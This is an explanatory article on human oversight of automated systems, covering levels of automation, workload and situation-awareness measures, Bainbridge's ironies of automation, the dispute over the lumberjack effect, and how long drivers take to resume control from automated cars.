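# Human oversight of autonomous systems: continuous monitoring, adaptive automation and decision support compared with handing a task over once

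## The roles a person can have, and how workload and awareness are measured

Human oversight of autonomous systems is the work that people keep when a machine can do most of a job. For example, pilots monitor an autopilot, and control-room staff watch over a chemical plant that mostly regulates itself. Engineers use the term function allocation for deciding which tasks the person does and which the machine does. A designer can allocate tasks once, before work starts, or give the person a continuing role: watching the machine as it runs, exchanging tasks with it as conditions change, or making decisions with its advice.

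Researchers have compared these designs since the 1970s, mostly on how hard the operator has to work, how well the operator knows what is going on, and how safe the result is. None of the three is easy to measure, and much of the disagreement in the field is about what a given score measures.

### One operator, four jobs

For example, an operator might be responsible for drones that inspect power lines. Each drone runs for an average of 9 minutes without attention and then needs 1 minute of her help, perhaps because it has lost sight of the next tower, so helping one drone takes a tenth of her time. A hazardous fault, such as a motor losing power above a road, occurs in 1 flight in 200, so at ten flights a day she meets one about every twenty working days. The system's design determines what she does with the rest of her time.

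Under a **one-off hand-over**, she assigns the flying and photography to the drone before launch, reads the photographs herself, and plans no later change unless something fails. When the drone stops and calls her, or its motor fails, she may be busy with yesterday's pictures and will not have been following the flight. This exposes her to the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who have not been doing a task are slower and worse at noticing when it fails and at taking it over.

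In **supervisory control**, she sets the goal (towers 40 to 60, ten metres from the wires), the drone flies itself, and she stays at the screen to watch and intervene when she sees a need. With a single drone, she watches for nine minutes for every minute she acts. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the spread of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

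In **adaptive automation**, the system initiates changes to the division of tasks during the work. Suppose the software detects that an operator has left three calls for help unanswered. It takes over sorting photographs and returns that job once she has caught up. The unanswered calls are the **trigger**, the event or measurement that makes the system change who does what. If she hands over the sorting herself by pressing a button, the design is **adaptable automation** instead.

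With **decision support**, the machine supplies information, warnings or recommendations, and she makes the choice. For example, she might get a message that an insulator on tower 52 is probably cracked, with a recommendation for a second pass, and she decides whether to order it.

Real systems mix these roles, often within one flight. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, gives the example of lateral and vertical navigation on an airliner. Pilots usually handle both at take-off. They may leave vertical navigation to the automation in the climb, often hand over both in the cruise, and may take either one back in the descent. A designer who had to fix the assignment for the whole flight would have only four options, and Inagaki finds none of them practical. The example favours his case because pilot and autopilot can each perform either function well, which is not true of many tasks.

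Inagaki also distinguishes two ways for a person and a computer to work together, both taken from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. In *sharing*, they work on one function at the same time. For example, the drone holds its distance from the wire while the operator steers it along. In *trading*, only one of them is responsible at a time, and responsibility passes back and forth. Every take-over, in which the person resumes control of a task the machine was doing, is a trade. Trading needs a rule about when control passes and who decides this, which sharing can often do without.

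### Four stages and ten levels

A label such as "supervisory control" doesn't specify how much the machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It divides a task into four stages, any of which a machine can take over to varying degrees.

The first stage is gathering information. The drone points its camera at each insulator and discards the blurred frames. A machine that filters information already affects what the person knows. Inagaki gives the example of an engine fire during take-off. Even if the sensors detect the fire, the fire bell stays silent until the aircraft has reached a certain height, for instance 400 feet, or until a set time has passed, because the designers judged that pilots are better off without the bell at that moment.

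The next step is analysing the information. The drone's software compares this year's picture with last year's and marks a crack that has grown, or estimates how much battery will remain at the last tower. In a cockpit, the enhanced ground proximity warning system combines a terrain database with the aircraft's position and colours the map red, amber or green according to the height of the ground ahead.

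The third stage is choosing what to do. The software recommends a second pass over tower 52. The collision-avoidance system on airliners also recommends actions, such as climbing. Pilots are supposed to start the manoeuvre within 5 seconds, though they may disregard the advice if they are sure it is wrong.

The last stage is acting, as when the drone flies the second pass itself. Aviation has kept the machine's authority low at this stage, but Inagaki doubts that it always should. In 1995 the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded at once to a ground warning and applied maximum thrust, but they did not retract the speed brakes they had deployed for the descent. The aircraft crashed. Inagaki holds that retracting the brakes automatically could have prevented the crash, and that hardly any situation calls for full thrust and speed brakes together.

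Researchers mostly use an older scale to describe the degree of automation within a stage. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed its ten levels in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulators. The middle column below paraphrases the simplified wording that Sheridan published in 1992 and that Inagaki reprints. The right-hand column applies the scale to a drone that meets rising wind.

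| Level | What the computer does | The drone in rising wind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator reads the wind speed, decides and flies |
| 2 | Lists every option | The screen shows: continue, wait, reroute, return |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | The screen shows: reroute, return |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen recommends: return |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if the person approves | The drone returns once she presses "accept" |
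| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in time | The drone returns in 20 seconds unless she cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs | The drone turns back and sends her a message |
| 8 | Acts, then informs if asked | The drone turns back; she learns why if she queries it |
| 9 | Acts, then informs if it sees fit | The drone turns back; the software decides whether to tell her |
| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the person | The drone turns back and accepts no input from her |

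Some steps between levels change the operator's control more than others. If she is looking elsewhere and does not respond, the action is blocked at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. From level 7 upward she can no longer prevent the action in advance, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what she hears about it afterwards.

A designer can also pick a different level for each stage. The inspection drone might gather pictures without human involvement, recommend a second pass (level 4), and fly it only if a person approves (level 5). The term *degree of automation* refers to both the stages the machine handles and its authority at each.

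According to the book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank wanted their levels to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or it isn't. The complaint that the levels give designers no guidance is misplaced, the book says, because the original report never intended any. A more serious doubt is whether the levels can predict how operators behave. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to comments by the researcher David Kaber, agreed with him that models of types and levels built on human information processing may not describe operators' behavior in complex systems, and that this leaves a "frustrating discrepancy" between prediction and observation. The stages and levels are therefore safe to use as a vocabulary for describing what a design does, but experiments, preferably with realistic work, are needed to show whether a higher level makes an operator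 slower or less aware.

### Workload

Workload is the share of a person's mental capacity that the work takes up, which is different from the time spent on it. An operator who helps one drone for one minute in every ten may use very little of her capacity, or a great deal, while watching for the other nine. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, defines workload more broadly, as the burden on the operator of meeting the demands of the mission, and notes that an apparently undemanding watching task can be extremely burdensome because it is boring.

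The Task Load Index, NASA-TLX for short, is the questionnaire that most of the studies in this field use. Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, built it from 16 experiments in which people rated 10 factors that might contribute to workload. Six scales survived. NASA's manual for the computer version sets out the procedure:

1. After the task, the operator marks each of the six scales on a line with 20 equal intervals, which gives a rating from 0 to 100. The performance scale runs from good to poor, so a high mark there means that she thinks she did badly.
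2. She then sees the scales in pairs, 15 pairs in all, and picks from each pair the one that contributed more to the workload of this task. The number of times she picks a scale, from 0 to 5, is its weight.
3. The program multiplies each rating by its weight, adds up the products and divides by 15, the sum of the weights.

Here is a score for the drone operator after an hour of supervisory control, with invented ratings.

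| Scale | What it asks | Rating | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, looking and deciding? | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity? | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure? | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Performance | How successful, from good to poor? | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | How hard did you have to work? | 55 | 3 | 165 |
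| Frustration | How irritated or stressed? | 35 | 1 | 35 |
| **Total** | | | **15** | **870** |

Her weighted score is 870 ÷ 15 = 58. Many researchers skip the pairs and average the ratings, which is known as the raw TLX. Her raw score is 270 ÷ 6 = 45, because the physical demand she dismissed as irrelevant now counts as much as the mental demand. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) notes that the two averages can differ greatly in particular cases. It is less clear whether the difference matters for research. Hart found 29 studies that compared the two versions, and the raw one was variously more, less or equally sensitive, "so it seems you can take your pick". A reader who compares scores across studies still needs to know which version each study used.

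Hart, who co-created the index, describes other weaknesses. A rating depends on what the person did just before, so an hour with one drone will feel lighter after an hour with six. People also stretch or shrink their use of the scale to fit the range of tasks in the experiment. The index has no agreed "redline", a score above which workload is too high, so nobody can tell from the operator's 58 whether she is overloaded. The score can be used to compare two designs that the same people tried under the same conditions. HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), a checklist of how well questionnaires were tested, adds that the original document reports a test of validity but no measure of reliability and no test of whether the six scales relate to one another as intended. Later studies have filled some of that gap. Nearly a quarter of the 550 articles in Hart's survey developed,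 evaluated or compared workload measures.

A questionnaire also relies on the operator's own account of herself, which a secondary task avoids. The experimenter gives her a small extra job, such as pressing a button whenever a tone sounds, and tells her to attend to it only as far as the drones allow. If she responds in half a second under one design and a full second under another, the second design probably leaves her less spare capacity. This inference fails if she neglects the drones to press the button faster, so the experimenter has to score both tasks. The choice of extra task matters too. Wickens, one of the three researchers behind the four-stage model, proposed that tasks interfere less when they use different senses. If he is right, reaction times to a tone can understate the load on an operator whose main task is mostly visual. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during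 Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) draws on the same idea in its study of vibration cues.

### Situation awareness

An operator can have a low workload and still lose track of the flight. The standard definition of situation awareness comes from the engineer Mica Endsley and has three levels, which are unrelated to the ten levels of automation. The first is perceiving what matters, such as that the battery stands at 40 per cent and the drone is drifting east. The second is understanding it, so that the operator recognises that a weak motor, not the wind, is causing the drift. The third is projecting what will happen next, in this case that the drone will not make it back across the road. A failure at the first level usually leads to failures at the other two, but an operator can also read every number on the screen correctly and still not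 realise that the drone is about to come down.

The most direct way to find out what an operator knows is to stop the work and ask her, as the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) does in a simulator. At a random moment, the experimenter freezes the simulation, blanks the displays and asks questions, ideally some at each level of awareness, such as how much battery is left, why the drone is drifting and whether it will reach the last tower. The experimenter then compares her answers with the true state of the simulation at the freeze. If she gets 9 of 12 right, her score is 75 per cent, and the pattern of errors shows at which level her awareness failed. The reference entry *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)* explains that the questions cannot wait until the end because people forget, reconstruct what they must have known and over-generalise. The random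 timing keeps operators from preparing.

SAGAT is arguably the most objective of the common methods, but it requires freezing the task, which is impossible with a real drone in flight. The interruptions also break up the task, so the method can't be used in very short trials, and the questions may teach participants what to watch. Some experimenters therefore leave the displays on and time the answers. Operators then don't have to rely on memory, but answering the questions adds to their workload.

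The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, is much cheaper. After the task the operator rates ten items, which fall into three groups. *Demand* covers how unstable, complex and variable the situation was. *Supply* covers the attention that she brought to it: her arousal, her concentration, how she divided her attention and how much capacity she had to spare. *Understanding* covers the quantity and quality of the information and her familiarity with the situation. The formula is

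SA = U − (D − S)

where U, D and S are the sums of the ratings in each group. The idea behind it is that demand hurts awareness only to the extent that it exceeds the attention available.

Suppose the operator rates each item out of ten, as participants did in Wang and colleagues' study, and her ratings add up to 17 for understanding, 18 for demand and 22 for supply. Her awareness score is 17 − (18 − 22) = 21. The next flight is windier. She follows it just as well, so her understanding stays at 17 and her supply at 22, but the gusts raise demand to 24. Her awareness score falls by more than a quarter, to 17 − (24 − 22) = 15, even though she rated her understanding the same on both flights.

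That is why SART partly measures workload. Two of its three components, demand and supply, are ratings of how taxing the situation was and how much attention the person gave it, which is close to what NASA-TLX measures under mental demand and effort. Wang and colleagues cite a study of licensed control-room operators that used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which ratings rise and fall together. Demand and supply grouped with mental demand, temporal demand and effort from NASA-TLX, while understanding formed its own group. Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 18 people monitored simulated cars and drones under six conditions, and the correlation between the NASA-TLX score and SART demand ranged from 0.55 to 0.90. Participants filled in both questionnaires straight after each trial, which may have raised the correlations somewhat, since a person in a gloomy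 mood tends to mark everything as hard. But the overlap in wording would produce a correlation anyway.

A deeper problem with any self-rating of awareness is that people may not know what they have missed. An operator who has not noticed a failing motor may still rate her understanding highly. An earlier comparison reported by Wang and colleagues found that SAGAT measured how accurate people's knowledge was, while SART was more closely related to their confidence and how well they thought they had done. SAGAT is clearly the better choice for questions about safety. SART is still useful where the task cannot be frozen, provided that researchers report its three components separately. The understanding component is then the most relevant to awareness, and a change in the total that comes from demand alone is better read as a change in workload.

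A study can't measure workload and infer awareness from it. Hart's survey found that the two were sometimes positively correlated, sometimes negatively and sometimes not at all. A busy operator may know more because she is engaged, or less because she is overloaded. An idle operator may have attention to spare for the screen, or may have stopped looking at it.

### Why experiments count missed faults

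Designers ultimately care about accidents, but these are usually too rare to compare designs by counting them. Suppose the drone operator misses 10 per cent of hazardous faults under one design and 5 per cent under another, and every missed fault causes a crash. If a hazardous fault occurs in 1 flight in 200, the first design produces one crash in 2,000 flights and the second produces one in 4,000. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this twofold difference at the usual level of statistical significance, a researcher would have to fly each design roughly 94,000 times.

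Experimenters therefore introduce faults deliberately in simulation, where nobody gets hurt. If a motor fails in every trial, the same comparison needs about 430 trials per design. The researcher records whether and how quickly the operator noticed the fault (detection), then whether she brought the drone down safely (recovery). Both measures matter because an operator can notice the failing motor in 3 seconds but lose the drone after spending the next 20 looking for the right command.

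Planting faults changes the behavior being studied. A participant who meets a failure in every trial, or even in every fifth, soon expects one and watches for it. A real operator has had weeks of uneventful flights, and some of the worst effects of automation on people seem to come from that experience. Good experiments reduce the problem by giving each participant a long run of normal operation and a single unannounced failure, but this leaves only one observation per person. Even then, participants know they are in an experiment. Miss rates from the laboratory can show which of two designs is better, but multiplying them by 1 in 200 to forecast crashes would probably give a figure that is too low.

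## Assigning tasks once, before the work begins

Engineers who assign tasks once have mostly relied on three rules: give each task to the person or machine that does it better, automate everything possible and leave the rest to people, or choose the cheapest arrangement. None of these rules directly covers what happens when the machine fails and a person has to step in, which is the subject of most research on fixed divisions of tasks.

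### Three rules

The psychologist Paul Fitts published the best-known rule in 1951, in a report on the future of air traffic control. It is a list of 11 statements, reprinted in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011). People were better than the machines of the day at six things: detecting faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a lot of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and applying great force smoothly, doing repetitive routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it completely, reasoning deductively (including calculation), and doing many things at once. A designer who followed the list literally would automate the five things machines did better and leave the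 other six to people.

Several entries in Fitts' list are out of date because software now recognises faces and learns general rules from examples. Fitts and his co-authors warned that they could not foresee what machines people would build. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a review by staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, suggests that the list may have no role in future decisions. Researchers still study it, however. For instance, *Fitts' List Revisited* (Mol, Prendergast and colleagues, 2025) examines it in a task that a person and a robot perform together.

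Sidney Dekker and David Woods raise a deeper objection. They argue that giving a task to a machine also changes the work left for the person, often in ways nobody planned. Fitts himself wrote in 1962 that his effort had been "trivial and somewhat misleading". De Winter and Dodou still defend his list because it is simple and matches how designers have divided work. They may well be right, but they say the list is a theory that explains allocation decisions after the fact and is not meant to guide engineers, so their defence is little help to someone designing a drone.

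Engineers follow the second rule, to automate everything possible, more often out of habit than as a policy. The operator gets whatever they could not work out how to automate. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) warned that this can leave the operator with "an arbitrary collection of tasks", with little thought given to how anyone will do them.

Under the third rule, the designer adds up the cost of the automation, the cost of the operator's time and the expected cost of failures, which is each failure's cost multiplied by its probability. Bainbridge notes that some phases of an industrial process stay manual simply because the product isn't worth the expense of automating them.

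Here is how the three rules might divide the inspection work.

| Task | Whoever does it better (1951 list) | Automate everything possible | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding ten metres from the wire | Drone | Drone | Drone |
| Reading photographs for cracks | Operator | Drone | Depends on the price of the software and of a missed crack |
| Finding a tower the drone has lost | Operator | Operator | Operator |
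| Landing after a motor fails | Operator | Operator, unless engineers can automate it | Depends on how often she succeeds |

Under the 1951 list, she has a recognisable job, judging photographs between calls for help. If the designer automates everything possible, she only has to find lost towers and occasionally deal with a failed motor, so most of her day is empty.

The cost rule, which looks the most exact, depends on how often the operator will lose the drone after a fault, and the designer rarely knows this. Suppose an automatic emergency landing would add $12 to the cost of each flight, a crash costs $20,000, and a hazardous fault occurs in 1 flight in 200. If the operator loses the drone in one such fault out of ten, there is one crash in 2,000 flights, or $10 a flight, and relying on her is cheaper. If she loses it half the time, crashes cost $50 a flight and the automatic landing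 is cheaper. Her failure rate depends partly on the allocation itself, since an operator who spends her day on photographs will probably lose the drone more often than one who spends it flying.

### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the control of industrial processes, thought that automation makes people poor rescuers by changing the rest of their job. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

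1. Designers automate what they know how to automate, so the operator keeps the rest. That usually includes dealing with abnormal conditions.
2. Abnormal conditions call for more skill than ordinary running, because something is wrong with the process and the usual actions may not work.
3. Skill fades without practice, and the automation has taken the practice away.
4. Good decisions also need an up-to-date picture of the process. People build this up by controlling it, and it takes time.
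5. Someone must therefore watch the automation closely enough to step in, but people are bad at watching for rare events.

She concludes that automation gives the operator "a task which is only possible for someone who is in on-line control".

Bainbridge's evidence on skill comes from studies of operators changing a plant's output. Experienced operators reached the new level smoothly with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators made the output swing above and below it. An expert who has spent a year monitoring may control the plant like a beginner, and when the output swings, he will find it hard to tell whether the fault or his own correction caused it. Bainbridge also reports a worry that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

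Operators need a current picture of the process, and she observes that manual operators may come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. A drone operator has only seconds if a motor fails above a road. How long people need to take back control is a separate subject.

One of the two problems in the fifth premise is attention. Bainbridge cites studies in which people watching a display where little happens stayed effective for no more than about half an hour. She adds that operators stop monitoring a machine that has worked well for a long time, a tendency that later researchers called complacency. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

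The other problem would remain even if the operator paid perfect attention. If a computer does the job because it decides faster and on more information than a person can, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them. She can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and it may look acceptable for too long because automatic control can mask a developing fault by correcting for it. For example, a drone's autopilot might speed up the other motors to make up for a weak one, so that the operator sees the drone drift only when those motors have no power left to add.

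De Winter and Dodou point out that much of this was already in the 1951 report. It urged great caution in assuming that people could take over when a machine broke down, and predicted that pilots who relied on the autopilot would lose some of their manual skill. Bainbridge's contribution was to connect these points.

Bainbridge argues mostly from what psychologists knew about memory, skill and attention, and her paper contains few measurements of people recovering from real failures. The third premise also depends heavily on how often the machine needs help. Bainbridge accepts that frequent alarms give operators plenty of practice, and that the most successful systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training. The drone operator looks for a lost tower six times an hour and will stay good at it, but she will probably be bad at landing on a failing motor unless she practises in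 a simulator.

### Experiments on recovery

In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of the argument. Participants made decisions in a navigation task with an expert system's help, at five levels of automation from fully manual to fully automatic. When the expert system failed, people who had worked with more automation generally took longer to decide for themselves. They also scored lower on situation awareness, but their workload ratings did not differ reliably. People lose little skill in a laboratory session, so the third premise is unlikely to explain these effects. Endsley and Kiris attributed them mainly to people passively receiving decisions instead of actively working them out. Intermediate levels of automation did less harm than full automation, which suggested using them as a compromise.

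In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber looked more closely at intermediate levels of automation. They split a control task into four functions (monitoring the displays, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out) and assigned these to the person, the computer or both in various combinations. Thirty people took part in simulated trials, in which the automation failed several times.

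In the experiment, people gained most from automation that carried out the actions, but only while it worked. When it failed, the people it had relieved of this function recovered worse. When the computer chose among the options, workload was lower and awareness was higher, though performance improved only slightly, so more automation doesn't always mean less awareness. People and computers that generated options jointly did worse than either did alone, so sharing a function isn't necessarily a safe middle course.

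Individual experiments of this kind are small and use different tasks, so in 2014 Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined 18 of them in a meta-analysis. Because few of the original papers reported effect sizes, the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment, once by degree of automation and once by result, and counted differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They then correlated the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means that the result rises with every step up in automation, −1 that it falls with every step, and 0 that there is no consistent relation. The table gives the average correlations.

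| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better performance while the machine worked and worse performance after it failed. Wickens and his colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that a taller tree falls harder. They found no middle level of automation that improved performance while the machine worked without worsening it after a failure.

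The other two results are less certain. Workload fell with more automation in six experiments, rose in two and showed no relation in four. The average did not reach the paper's cut-off for significance (t = −1.28, with −1.36 required). One of the two experiments in which workload rose is the 1999 experiment, which is odd because its summary reports lower workload when the computer did the choosing. Awareness fell in five experiments, rose in two and did not change in four.

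The researchers also looked at six experiments that compared machines that only gather and analyse information with machines that also choose an action. The correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. They concluded that the danger grows sharply once the machine starts choosing actions, and that people who may have to take over should keep some part in choosing and carrying them out. The advice is plausible, but only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, so the −0.90 is an average of two numbers.

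### The dispute over professional operators

In 14 of the 18 experiments, the participants were students. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who already doubted that levels of automation could predict behavior in complex systems, asked whether the trade-off would appear among professionals. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they reanalysed four studies from nuclear power plant simulators.

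In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and the crew helped when systems failed. Jamieson and Skraaning searched the data for moments when operators had fallen out of the loop, found 17 probable cases, had experts examine them, and concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred. For a 1998 study, they tried to work out from technical records how automated each scenario had been, and found that they could justify almost any answer. If that is typical, "degree of automation" may not be measurable in a working control room.

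The other two were controlled experiments from 2002 on software that guides operators through procedures. In one, more automation made routine work more efficient and had no detectable effect on failure handling, awareness or workload, but the participants were mostly engineers working alone, which made the experiment less realistic. In the other, awareness improved as automation increased. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) makes the full case against the lumberjack effect, based on a full-scale simulator experiment with expert operators.

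Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the 2019 paper had not properly tested the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the software itself stops or gives bad advice. In the 2019 paper, a valve in the plant's pressure relief system would not close, but the procedure software kept working throughout, so one would expect it to help the crew.

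They also criticized the awareness measure, in which operators judged how important various plant readings were. A person can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether it is open. They added that the experiment could have missed a real difference with only eight crews in each condition, and that it had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance in a failure. Operators also reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty with more automation, which fitted the lumberjack effect, but Jamieson and Skraaning had given these ratings little weight.

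Skraaning and Jamieson replied in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2023) that defining failure too narrowly limits what such models can explain, and they used three aviation events to challenge the narrow definition. They have a point, because Wickens himself had earlier used a wider one. In his part of *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (2013), a joint article with Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, he wrote that the costs arise when automation fails, or when "the systems or sensors controlled by automation" do.

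The distinction matters to the drone operator because the autopilot can help her bring the drone down if a motor fails, but she has to manage without it if it misjudges the distance to the wire. The laboratory evidence on recovery is mostly about cases like the misjudged distance, while the 2019 experiment is about a case like the failed motor, so both results can be right. *Impact of Automation*, a study of rail signalling by Balfe et al., is consistent with this reading. Perceived workload fell as automation increased, in both normal and disrupted running, and the disruption was to the timetable rather than to the automation.

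There is very little evidence either way for professionals whose automation itself fails. Jamieson and Skraaning list four studies from the meta-analysis that used professional or military participants. Only one, with air traffic controllers, contributed a result for performance after a failure, and it found no effect. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open for real work settings.

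Wickens also doubts that the trade-off is inevitable. In 2010 he and others reported that more automation did not necessarily make people worse at responding to failures, and he suggests that clear displays and training to expect surprises may protect them. Slides from NASA contain similar advice to make the automation transparent. The meta-analysis found no benefit from better displays, but it included so few experiments that it could easily have missed one. Until someone runs the missing experiment, designers would be wise to assume that the trade-off is real if operators must take over when the automation fails.

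### When a fixed division works

*What to Automate* (2013) attributes the unexpected losses from automation largely to the practice of fixing its type and level in advance. The experiments on degree of automation can't establish this, because they only compare one fixed division of tasks with another. They are evidence that performance after a failure is worse under some fixed divisions than others. Testing whether it helps to change the division during the work would require experiments that change it.

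Bainbridge's argument applies only where a person has to take over when the automation fails. Where nobody has to, the operator's loss of skill and attention matters much less, and a fixed division can be the best design. She advises shutting the process down automatically wherever this is simple and cheap. Where a failure develops within seconds, she wants a reliable automatic response whatever it costs, and if that is impossible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she advises against building the plant. The hard cases are those in between, such as an aircraft in flight, which cannot simply stop.

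Some nuclear reactors need almost no intervention to stay safe. Dickerson and colleagues explain that in large water-cooled reactors, the nuclear reaction slows as the temperature rises, a physical property that requires no operator or machinery. Some newer designs also rely on gravity or the natural circulation of the coolant to keep the reactor safe in an emergency. People can still defeat such a system, for instance by leaving a bypass valve closed after maintenance. Even a quick-thinking operator may not be able to undo that earlier mistake once an emergency begins.

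A fixed division of tasks also works only if the owner can tolerate its failures. This is true of standing permission rules for AI agents too, where wrongly renaming a file matters less than wrongly deleting one. Conditions must also stay close to what the designer expected, because nobody will revise the allocation when they change. A drone that flies well in a sheltered valley in summer may need help every two minutes on a windy coast, leaving an operator who was assigned to read photographs little time to read them.

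The inspection company could reasonably fix the division of tasks in advance for calm days over farmland. If a motor weakens, the drone lands at once in the field below, the company collects it in the morning, and the operator can keep reading photographs. Over a road, landing at once may be the drone's most dangerous option. Unless the engineers can make the drone reach open ground by itself, the company needs someone following the flight.

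## Taking control back at short notice

If one of the inspection drone's motors fails above a road, the operator has only seconds to take over. Most of what researchers know about such take-overs comes from studies of cars. Carmakers have tried to sell automation that drives by itself on a motorway, lets the driver read or watch a film, and signals the driver to take over when it reaches its limits. Engineers call this conditional automation, or Level 3 on the Society of Automotive Engineers scale. At Level 2, the driver must watch the road throughout.

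### From the warning to the first action

Suppose a car is driving itself at 100 km/h while the driver watches a film, and its sensors detect roadworks that its software can't handle. The steps below combine the accounts in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) and *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025).

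1. The car detects that it is approaching its limit. How early it does so determines the *time budget*, the time from the warning until the automation can no longer cope. A budget of 7 seconds at this speed means detecting the roadworks 194 metres ahead.
2. It issues a take-over request, usually a sound and a message on a display, and keeps driving.
3. The driver looks up from the film.
4. He puts his hands on the wheel and a foot on a pedal.
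5. He rebuilds his situation awareness. He sees the cones, understands that his lane is closing, and judges whether the van beside him will leave a gap.
6. He chooses between braking and changing lanes.
7. He brakes or steers.

The steps overlap, and a driver can brake or swerve before understanding the situation. Liang and colleagues call this "rush control" and expect it when the time budget is too short. They call the time budget minus the take-over time the *take-over buffer*, which is negative when the driver takes over too late.

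### Touching the controls and understanding the road

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. They measured the time from the warning, or from the hazard itself if there was no warning, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The 520 group averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 take-overs in real cars from four manufacturers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

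These times measure how long the driver takes to act on the controls. Many studies count a take-over once the driver has turned the wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way. Liang and colleagues treat this as the driver's first conscious input, unlike putting his hands on the wheel, which takes about the same time across scenarios and may be mostly reflex. But a startled driver can turn the wheel by 2 degrees without knowing what is in the next lane, so reaching this threshold doesn't prove that he has understood the situation on the road.

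Understanding is harder to time because no sensor registers when it is complete. Much of the evidence is indirect and comes from giving drivers different time budgets. In a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers at 120 km/h acted after 2.10 seconds on average when they had 5 seconds, and after 2.89 seconds when they had 7. Even with 7 seconds, their situation awareness was low. In 2024, Wu and colleagues tried budgets from 3 to 15 seconds. They recommended a budget of 15 seconds, although the average take-over time never exceeded 3.5 seconds.

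Drivers therefore seem to need several seconds more to understand the traffic than to act on the controls, though the experiments don't establish how many. In the studies that Liang and colleagues tabulate, the recommended time budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because researchers used different standards. Some looked for safe driving and others for comfort. In one study, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

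Drivers take much longer to take over when they are in no hurry. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites a range of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds for take-overs without urgency. In another experiment, with a 60-second countdown, people took 19.8 seconds on average. They could surely have been faster, but they had time to check the mirrors and adjust the seat. A short take-over time can be a bad sign, since several studies Zhang and colleagues reviewed found quick but dangerous braking or steering when time was short.

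### Why the average misleads

A designer who knows that drivers take 5.7 seconds on average might think a budget of 10 seconds generous. Whether it is depends on the slow drivers. Measured take-over times have a long tail on the slow side, and a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, has the same shape. Assume a median of 5 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5 for the logarithms. The average is then 5 × e^(0.5²/2) ≈ 5.7 seconds. The share of drivers who need more than 10 seconds follows in three steps:

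1. On the logarithmic scale, 10 seconds lies ln(10) − ln(5) = 0.693 above the median.
2. Dividing by the standard deviation gives 0.693 ÷ 0.5 = 1.386 standard deviations.
3. The share of a bell curve beyond that point is 1 − Φ(1.386) ≈ 0.083, where Φ is the share below it.

About 8.3 per cent of take-overs, or one in twelve, come too late, although the average driver has more than 4 seconds to spare. The same calculation for other budgets gives these figures:

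| Time budget | Take-overs that come too late |
|---|---|
| 5.7 seconds (the average) | 40% |
| 7 seconds | 25% |
| 10 seconds | 8.3% |
| 15 seconds | 1.4% |
| 20 seconds | 0.3% |

The spread matters as much as the median. With the same median, only 1 per cent of drivers would take longer than 10 seconds if the standard deviation were 0.3, but 16 per cent would if it were 0.7.

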